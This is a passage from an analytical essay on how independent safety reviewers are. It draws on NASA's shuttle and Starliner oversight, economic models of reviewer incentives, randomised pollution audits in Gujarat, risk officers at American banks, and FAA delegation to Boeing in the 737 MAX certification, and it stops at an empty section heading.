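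O'Keefe had some reason for this, since reviewers sometimes rely on one another. But the Academy's two refusals led to further work on the part whose failure had destroyed Challenger, and no one has shown that the Academy's involvement made NASA's managers careless.

NASA also promised to review all of the shuttle's waivers by January 2004, which went further than the Board had asked. More than a third had gone unreviewed for over ten years. But NASA gave the work to the shuttle program, which had created the waivers, and the Board doubted that the program could examine them critically. Reviewers would have had to clear around 25 waivers a day, including weekends, to get through more than 3,000 in about four months.

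### The present arrangement

NASA eventually divided the single authority that the Board had proposed into three. The engineering authority runs through the agency's chief engineer, the safety authority through its chief of safety and mission assurance, and the medical authority through its chief health and medical officer. Each has delegates at the field centres and in the programs, and disputes go to higher levels as in the example of the satellite's valve. If danger to people remains after everyone has done what they can, the program manager and the technical authorities must consent to the risk, and so must the people who will bear it. On a crewed flight, the astronauts or someone who speaks for them must give that consent.

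An early test came in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer and the chief of safety both refused to endorse the launch because foam could still come off one part of the tank. Michael Griffin, by then Administrator, heard their reasons and decided to launch. Neither official appealed further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

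This was a considerable improvement over the handling of the 2003 request for photographs, because the objection reached the top of the agency in writing before the launch. However, the two officials could not stop the launch if the Administrator, who was responsible for both schedule and safety, decided to proceed. The arrangement gave reviewers a hearing and made a senior official take personal responsibility for overruling them.

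The Board wanted an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The reorganisation of May 2026 puts the engineering authority under the associate administrator. Whether NASA still meets the Board's standard depends on whether he gave up responsibility for schedule and cost when the mission directorates began reporting directly to the Administrator.

### Starliner

NASA's clearest recent test of this system involved Boeing's Starliner, a spacecraft that NASA did not own. Under the Commercial Crew Program, NASA pays companies to carry astronauts to the space station, and it wanted two providers so that it would never depend on one. SpaceX began regular flights in 2020. Starliner first flew with a crew on 5 June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a trip planned to last about eight days.

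Starliner lost five thrusters as it approached the station and could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA kept the capsule in orbit for 93 days while engineers studied the fault, then brought it home without its crew in September. The astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to investigate Starliner's crewed flight, and published the team's 312-page report a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the main findings. Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that its thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and investigators concluded that the agency had in effect mischaracterised how serious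 it was.

As with the shuttle's foam, a component performed outside its limits, the spacecraft survived, and managers treated its survival as a reason to fly again. The shuttle program of 2003 could accept such a risk largely on its own authority, but NASA's rules in 2024 required the technical authorities to agree, so officials outside the program formally accepted the thrusters too. Taking the waiver power away from the program did not prevent the error, perhaps because those officials relied on much the same explanation of the earlier failures.

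The investigators also interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about the argument over how to bring the crew home. Some felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Some took the program's optimistic presentations for lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled shouting. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator since December 2025, said witnesses routinely described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

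Officials had given a calmer account in 2024. Steve Stich, the program's manager, told reporters that the decision to return the capsule empty was unanimous and that the meetings were tense but not heated, The Space Review reported at the time. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024*, published in early 2025, commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The report also calls open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA and records no evidence of any.

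Both accounts may be accurate, since people can find dissent exhausting without fearing dismissal and can vote unanimously after an ugly argument. But the Panel, though as independent of NASA's programs as any reviewer in this history, had approved the shuttle contract in 1996, three years before others warned of problems. Its members visit NASA quarterly, do not normally carry out detailed technical analysis, and learn a great deal from talking with the agency's leaders. Investigators who questioned line engineers about one mission heard things that the Panel apparently had not.

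NASA did not formally declare the thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was in orbit. A declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to the agency's safety office. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Panel, as saying that without one it remained unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who would decide. Many staff came to believe that their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

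The Board anticipated this in 2003 and wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. A waiver procedure applies only after someone acknowledges that a requirement has not been met. If the program decides whether an event is serious enough to report, it can keep the question from the technical authority without asking for a waiver. NASA finally classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026. Six days later, NASA announced the Panel's next annual report, which recommended that the agency require timely declarations.

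Starliner's return shows how difficult it is to judge a reviewer by outcomes. Another thruster failed while the empty capsule was returning, leaving only one to control that movement. Had the last one failed too, any crew on board would have died. Starliner landed safely, so a simple tally would count the decision to fly it empty as a wrongful block, although the new thruster failure suggests that the decision was right. The decision also had fairly minor drawbacks because another company's capsule could collect the astronauts, whereas Columbia's managers had no spare vehicle waiting.

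### How much the contract mattered

The investigators named three root causes: NASA had managed the early development at a distance, Boeing's systems engineering had been inadequate, and the program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers. None of these was a missing technical authority. Aerospace America quotes the finding that NASA's "limited touch" approach to the early development left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft confidently.

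In its report for 2025, the Panel makes a similar criticism of NASA's contracts. It found that agreeing fixed prices for spacecraft still under development had blurred responsibilities and reduced the agency's ability to supervise the engineering, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The 1996 shuttle contract had also reduced NASA's supervision, by replacing oversight with insight. In both cases, NASA's reviewers kept the formal right to object but saw less of the work, which made it harder to know when to object.

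The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has approved of consolidation elsewhere. NASA created a Moon to Mars Program Office to bring the separate offices of Artemis, its program of crewed flights to the Moon, under what the Panel called "one coherent hierarchy". The Panel credited the change with better execution and risk management, and its report a year later again noted improved oversight. This is respectable evidence for a single executive, though it rests on the Panel's judgement rather than a count of defects found. The technical authorities remained outside the new office, so the example supports consolidating a program but doesn't show that the program should control its own waivers.

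### Culture, budget and schedule

A rival explanation is that NASA's formal structure mattered less than what people had come to regard as normal and how much money and time they had. Its best-known source is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Vaughan studied the records and concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules, contrary to the usual account that they had knowingly broken them to meet a schedule. Each time the booster seals showed unexpected damage, engineers and managers analysed it, found a reason to consider it acceptable and documented their decision. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

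Foam fits the description closely, and Starliner's thrusters seem to as well. The idea also gives reason to doubt that a technical authority would solve the problem. The people who normalised the damage to Challenger's seals included the engineers who knew them best. An independent engineer with the same data and the same history of safe flights could well accept the next small departure too, in good faith.

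But structure was also part of Vaughan's explanation. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work and the volume of paperwork kept information from people who might have interpreted it differently. The Board consulted her, and its account of the foam history uses her idea alongside its criticism of who held waiver authority.

Money and schedule affected decisions that no technical authority controls. In 2000 NASA presented Congress with a list of safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until 2012 and beyond, then deferred or refused nearly all of them for lack of funds. Before Columbia's last flight, managers were under pressure to meet a launch date for a section of the space station. Starliner's managers faced subtler schedule pressure. Their launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the launch was officially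 less than six months away. Staff that close to a launch date always have a reason to put off a long test until after the flight.

The Board gave these causes great weight. Its formal statement of organisational causes lists the compromises made to win approval for the shuttle, years of limited resources, shifting priorities and schedule pressure before communication and the chain of command. It also observed that a culture can survive reorganisations. Yet it judged that better management practices had critical limitations as a remedy and that changing the structure offered the best chance of success.

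That choice is easier to defend as a practical judgement than as a finding about causes. An Administrator can move the waiver power in a few months but cannot change a culture by order, and only Congress can supply the money. NASA's history after Challenger does not show that structural reform fails, because NASA never gave the new safety office the authority or independent funding the Rogers Commission had intended. Starliner is stronger evidence for the rival explanation, since by 2024 NASA did have separate technical authorities and its wish for a second provider still influenced engineering decisions.

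In its 2025 report, the Panel named four conditions for a strong technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders. A reorganisation can provide independence and perhaps help make standards consistent, but resources and support depend on budgets and the people in charge. Budget cuts were reducing NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ. An authority with full power over waivers but too few engineers would have to accept the program's analysis, much as the shuttle's safety staff did.

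### What accident reports cannot show

Unlike most accident investigators, the Columbia Board also examined organisations with good records, but it selected them because of those records. Comparing a known failure with known successes can suggest which differences matter, but it cannot show how often programs with NASA's structure fail, or how often programs with an independent authority fail anyway.

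The shuttle flew too few times after Columbia for its record to show whether safety had improved. NASA lost Challenger on the program's 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. It completed the 87 flights in between without losing a shuttle, and the program controlled its own safety funding throughout. After Columbia, NASA flew 22 more flights without a loss. If nothing had improved and the chance of losing a shuttle had stayed at 2 in 113, it would still have had about a 68 percent chance of doing so. Bringing that chance below 5 percent would have taken some 168 flights without a loss, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in its history.

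Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators read old records. An email about foam looks like a warning once the wing has failed, but NASA's engineers wrote many worried emails about problems that turned out to be harmless.

NASA's waiver records could provide better evidence than its accidents. The Board's total of 3,233 includes only waivers in force, not requests the program had refused. If NASA published requests, refusals and dates for the years before and after it moved the power to grant waivers outside its programs, an analyst could see whether the technical authorities refuse more often, and whether approvals still become more common as a launch approaches.

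## Who chooses, pays and hears the reviewer

Before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle program paid for the safety staff who checked it. The accident board could show where the money came from, but not how much milder the staff's findings were because of it. To measure that, researchers need to compare reviewers who do the same work but are paid by different parties. Four economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, using a lottery. Others have compared American banks, but they could not run a lottery, so their results are harder to interpret. Two older economic models explain why it might matter who pays the reviewer.

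### Rewarding what an employer can count

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and employees would respond strongly to a bonus. Most jobs combine several tasks. If only one task earns a bonus, employees give up bonus pay when they spend time on the others, so an employer who cares about all the tasks may do better to offer no bonus.

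Suppose the head of the weather satellite program has 40 hours a week to divide between speeding up the work and following up odd test results. The first 20 hours on either task are worth $10,000 each to the agency, and further hours on the same task are worth $2,000 each. The agency gets the most value, $400,000 a week, when she spends 20 hours on each. On a flat salary, she has no reason to prefer one task and will probably divide her time as the agency asks. If the agency then pays her a $50 bonus for every hour she spends on the schedule, she loses $50 for every hour she spends on test results. She spends all 40 hours on the schedule and earns $2,000 in bonuses, while the value of her work to the agency falls by $160,000, to $240,000 a week.

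Raising the program head's bonus for keeping to schedule would change nothing, because she already spends every hour on the schedule. The agency could also reward her for following up test results, but it would need something to count. If it counted closed anomalies, she would have a reason to close them quickly, perhaps by blaming the test rig. The agency would do better to pay her a flat salary, or to let her keep the schedule bonus and pay someone else a salary to follow up test results. This argument for separate reviewers applies even if the program head is careful and honest.

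The reward need not be money. Pressure to fly, as on Starliner, would have a similar effect on how managers spend their time. Dividing the work achieves little if the program head still writes the reviewer's appraisal, because the reviewer then has a stake in the program head's schedule. A salaried reviewer also has no financial reason to work hard. The model assumes that people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, which seems plausible for an engineer who cares whether the valves work but less so for a contractor paid by the report.

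### Paying two people to disagree

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) analyses a decision-maker who wants evidence on both sides of a question but can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows. Hiring two partisans can then be cheaper than hiring one neutral investigator.

Suppose the agency's chief can launch the satellite, replace its valve or order more tests. Someone could look for evidence that the test rig made the valve stick, which would support launching, or for evidence that the valve is flawed, which would support replacing it. Each search takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If only one search finds evidence, the chief acts on it. If both or neither do, she orders more tests.

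If a single investigator does nothing, the chief will always order more tests, so she must pay him only when she launches or replaces the valve. If he makes one search, the chance of one of those decisions is 40 percent. If he makes both, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent. The second search raises his chance of payment by only 8 percentage points, so it is worth his $1,000 of effort only if the payment is at least $12,500. He will collect that 48 percent of the time, so the agency will pay $6,000 on average.

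Now suppose the chief hires two advocates and pays one only if the chief decides to launch and the other only if the chief decides to replace the valve. When both advocates search, each gets paid 24 percent of the time, and an advocate who does not search is never paid. A payment of about $4,170 is enough to make each search. On average, the chief pays each advocate $1,000, or $2,000 in all, which is a third of what the neutral investigator costs.

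The neutral investigator is expensive because evidence he finds for one side cancels evidence he finds for the other. If he finds both, which happens 16 percent of the time, he earns nothing unless he hides the evidence for one side. An advocate also has a reason to hide whatever hurts his case, but his opponent is looking for it. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to employers who can pay for the information itself. Partisans still cost less than impartial investigators in that case.

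A program head already advocates for launching, regardless of her contract, and in a single-executive structure she also judges the arguments. The model therefore implies that it is better to have someone outside the program argue against her and let their common superior decide. NASA handles disputes with its technical authorities in roughly this way.

The opposing advocates also need similar resources. If the advocate for replacing the valve has no rig of his own and finds evidence only 10 percent of the time, the chief will launch in 36 percent of cases and replace the valve in 6 percent, even though evidence for both options is equally common. The shuttle's safety staff had a similar disadvantage.

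Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning favours paying a reviewer a flat salary, while Dewatripont and Tirole's favours paying for winning the argument, which would tempt a real reviewer to exaggerate. Both models assume that the employer cannot observe how good the reviewer's work is. An employer who could check a sample of that work might pay for accuracy instead, an approach that has been tried in Gujarat.

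### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in water and air, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

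The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the scheme had strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Factories that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

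Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 factories, mostly textile plants, that were subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

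| Question | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the readings? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random fifth of them |
| What does accuracy earn? | Nothing | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees an audit |

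Auditors under the new rules knew that the colleges might repeat their readings, but the colleges came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the top rate and the least accurate quarter received the bottom rate, which kept the average rate at 45,000 rupees. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator what they found.

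Those visits showed how inaccurate the old reports were. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose that band, because a reading there complies with the law without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

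The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported 39 percent of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

The most useful result for judging reviewers elsewhere comes from the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within its limit when it worked under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

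### What the factories did about it

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

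The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and most of them remained over the limit. This is probably because the regulator seldom punished small violations, so a factory slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported it honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent.

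So independence changed what auditors reported, but the reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act. Even a completely honest safety office could have little effect on the product if the executive who receives its findings rarely acts on them.

### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, and the sample was too small to test each rule separately, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing the auditor matters more than paying the auditor. The rules also depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even if a central fund paid them. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and do no more work, or accept a side payment from the factory. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even a willing auditor would have to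 skip readings.

Some results hint at the effects of the separate parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at factories under those rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the pay caused the jump, but something else could have, because every factory under the new rules got the change at the same time. At factories under the old rules, auditors were also more accurate when the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients. Higher income alone seems unlikely to explain the main result, since firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money in both cases but reported more honestly only under the new rules.

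An organisation that only moved its reviewers' salaries to a central budget would have copied one of the four parts, so it should not expect false reports to fall by anything like 80 percent.

### From hired auditors to employees

The old Gujarat rules are more like an AI company choosing and paying its own outside evaluators than an aircraft maker's employees certifying its designs for a regulator. Employees differ from hired auditors in several ways, not all of which affect independence in the same way.

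In-house reviewers probably have less room to improve than the Gujarat auditors. Many of those auditors seem to have made up numbers, whereas the tester with the sticking valve recorded his result honestly and softened only his description of it. But an employee depends more on one client than an audit firm does. A firm that loses a factory can look for another, while a tester who offends the program head may lose his promotion or his job.

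He also knows the designers much better than an auditor who visits three times a year. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors responded strongly to incentives, which counts against the broadest version of that argument but is weaker evidence about people who have known the designers well for six years.

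It also matters whether anyone can repeat the reviewer's work. A second team can measure pollution by a standard method and compare the result with a legal limit. It could also repeat a fifth of the tester's valve runs, but nobody can repeat a judgement that a spacecraft is ready for its first crew. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning therefore applies to reviewers too. If the agency pays them for accuracy on repeatable tests, they have a reason to neglect the judgements that others cannot check, which may be the more important part of the job.

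Not every organisation can assign reviewers by lottery. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing. Safety reviewers presumably need at least as much time to learn a rocket engine. The researchers also observed their auditors for only two years, and warn that over a longer period the people who repeat the readings might begin to collude with the auditors.

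Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study closer to the in-house case, in which John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside one credit-rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team, and differences between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Distance from the customers may therefore have mattered even within one firm, though the teams' jobs also differed in other ways. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

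### Risk officers at American banks

A bank's traders can earn large bonuses from investments that make steady profits for years and then lose a great deal at once. The danger is harder to measure than the profits, so banks face the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Many have appointed a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the whole bank. Banks gave these officers very different amounts of power before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which tested all of them at about the same time.

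Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings, they built a yearly index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combines six facts:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer has executive rank;
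- whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
- whether that committee meets more often than is usual at other banks.

Their main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the average bank between 1995 and 2010, this was 4.7 percent. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index could expect about 4.4 percent the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the same difference in the index was associated with tail risk of about 4.1 percent. Both effects are moderate. During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. Some of the crisis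 estimates are very large, and Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about them.

It is less clear what the stronger risk officers prevented. Banks with higher scores initially appeared to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

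Ellul and Yerramilli also examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee separately. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality. That fits what happened in Gujarat, where a finding had more effect when its recipient was able and willing to act on it. But when Ellul and Yerramilli followed individual banks over time, neither component on its own predicted tail risk.

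The index does not record whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined that question in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, using a sample of up to 372 American banks. According to slides for a 2011 conference in Helsinki, Aebi and colleagues had information on reporting lines for only 86 banks in 2006, and they measured share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

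Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, lost less of their share value and earned a better return on equity. Kirschenmann (2011), discussing the paper, pointed out that merely having a risk officer made no difference. Standard measures of good corporate governance mostly did not help either. If the result is right, a bank gains something when its risk officer has access to people who can overrule the chief executive, but little from the position alone.

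### Whether safe banks choose strong risk officers

All such comparisons are hard to interpret because banks choose their own reporting lines. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 10 percent in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose 30 percent, and the reporting line has no effect on either kind. If the risk officer reports to the board at 40 of the cautious banks but only 10 of the bold ones, banks with that reporting line will lose 14 percent on average and the others 26 percent. A researcher who could not observe caution might wrongly attribute the difference of 12 percentage points to the reporting line.

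A well-run bank may well choose both low risk and a strong risk officer, because the same directors want both. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. They contrast it with a hedging channel, in which a bank that plans to take large risks hires a strong risk officer to control those risks. Hedging would make strong risk officers look less effective than they are, since they would be most common at the riskiest banks.

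The Russian financial crisis of 1998 helps distinguish the hedging explanation from the business model explanation. If banks were hedging, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk management more than others afterwards. Instead, they had lower risk management scores over the following decade and showed no sign of catching up. This favours the business model explanation and makes the simple comparison between banks harder to trust.

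In response, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference, such as a lasting culture of caution. But a bank's attitude to risk can also change, as when a new board cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To deal with that, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude should not affect what its peers did. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk.

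This method is sensible, but it assumes that we can learn nothing else about a bank's later risk from its peers' reforms. That may not hold, because a 1999 law relaxed restrictions on what American banks could do, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways that had nothing to do with risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing appetites for risk cannot explain the whole association, and they rightly describe the two explanations as very difficult to separate.

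Aebi and colleagues recorded reporting lines in 2006, so the losses of 2007 and 2008 cannot have caused them. But their regressions compare different banks, and directors who insist on hearing from the risk officer may also insist on safer lending, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the reporting line. The work with better tools for inferring cause does not measure the reporting line.

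Other research supports the idea that lenders with powerful risk managers tend to have lower losses. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Keys and others, in which mortgages defaulted less often if the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. Ellul concluded in a later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), that a strong risk function can restrain tail risk when it is compatible with the bank's business model and culture. That condition is a substantial concession to the view that culture matters more than structure.

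Some practitioners doubted that reporting lines mattered much. In *Reporting for duty*, a trade press article, Bimal Patel of the advisory firm RiskMetrics saw "no compelling evidence" that having risk officers report to the chief executive would have reduced the weaknesses that the crisis exposed. According to the article, the head of risk at Goldman Sachs reported even lower, to the chief financial officer. Patel's remark is consistent with the finding by Aebi and colleagues that reporting to the board was an advantage but reporting to the chief executive was not. It is also a reason not to assume that every step up the hierarchy makes a risk officer more independent. The chief executive is more senior than the finance chief, but may be even more committed to the bank's current strategy.

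A rule that forced only banks above a certain size to move the reporting line would allow a better test, because researchers could compare banks just above the threshold with those just below it. Even then, some banks might change the reporting line only on paper. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, while traders and executives keep the real power. Researchers would therefore need to know how often the board had refused something because the risk officer objected, which banks do not normally publish.

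## Testing and data checks run by the organisation under test

Just as banks employ their own risk officers, manufacturers employ many of the people who check their products on behalf of a regulator. An engineer in this role works for the company but makes decisions for the regulator. Aircraft and car makers have had serious failures under such arrangements. Drug companies also pay their own checkers, but they give some of them powers and information that checkers at the aircraft and car makers lacked.

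### Certification by a manufacturer's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every aircraft built in the United States before an airline can use it. It has too few engineers to examine every part of a modern airliner, so the law lets it delegate. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization program, created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, a company forms a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. The company, as applicant, must show that its design meets the rules. The FAA must then find that it does, but members of the company's unit make many of those findings.

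Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf approve designs, witness tests and inspect whether parts match the approved drawings. The FAA issues the type certificate, which approves the design as a whole, and is supposed to review anything novel or critical to safety itself. But in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

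The FAA had relied on company engineers for decades before 2005, but it appointed them individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new program let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives, who numbered about 1,500. Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that fewer questions would reach the agency. Representatives therefore normally raised concerns inside Boeing, and the company's managers decided what to take to the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. If that office objected to a design, Boeing could appeal to more senior FAA managers, who sometimes overruled their own experts.

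An engineer who had worked under both arrangements told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to expect to lose their livelihoods if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make. He thought this check no longer existed. The FAA could still withdraw a representative's status, but it rarely did, and one case took more than three years.

### How Boeing described MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019.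 Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the record of their meeting, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep calling it MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. One of the FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing concurred. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about the discussion. Boeing replied in a 2020 letter that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but it left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

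The FAA is meant to look hardest at what is new. By presenting MCAS as an extension of something familiar, Boeing influenced how much scrutiny it would get, before anyone had to judge whether it was safe. NASA's managers had similar influence over the scrutiny of Starliner when they did not declare its thruster failures a mishap.

Other representatives raised concerns closer to the defects that later proved fatal. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a Boeing test pilot had trouble during a flight, a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues reviewed the second concern, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA. Four representatives knew that a Boeing pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, a delay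 he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule specifically required the representatives to report the result, and the committee found no sign that they did.

In March 2016 the program's two leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had delegated the MCAS approvals to the company and did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The FAA increased Boeing's share of the certification tasks from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

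Democratic staff wrote the committee's account, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee accepts that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent. That is perhaps more troubling than a violation, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would have changed little.

The account also gives some support to critics of divided oversight. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in flights it affected, but they worked in a different office from the colleagues responsible for training and for overseeing Boeing, and did not tell them. The committee blamed this partly on the lack of a central FAA authority over the whole certification. Information about MCAS was therefore held up both within Boeing and between FAA offices, and only the failure within Boeing had anything to do with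 who paid the reviewers.

It is unclear whether the FAA would have stopped MCAS if it had known everything about the system. An international team of regulators that reviewed the certification thought that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls. This is plausible, though the team already knew about the crashes. The FAA's own review had failed on an earlier Boeing airliner, the 787. Batteries on two 787s caught fire in 2013. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission when it reviewed the assessment.

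### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, during the busiest period of MAX certification. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The program's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict trouble because nobody had a comparable reward for finding a reason to delay.

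These figures measure how people felt and don't show how many approvals were wrong. To estimate that number, someone would have had to recheck a random sample of approvals, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The FAA audited Boeing's unit, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency's oversight often turned up paperwork errors rather than hazards.

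In a survey of FAA staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. However, 69 percent of respondents across that organisation said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, which would be surprising if most of them were disaffected.

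### What Boeing changed, and what it left alone

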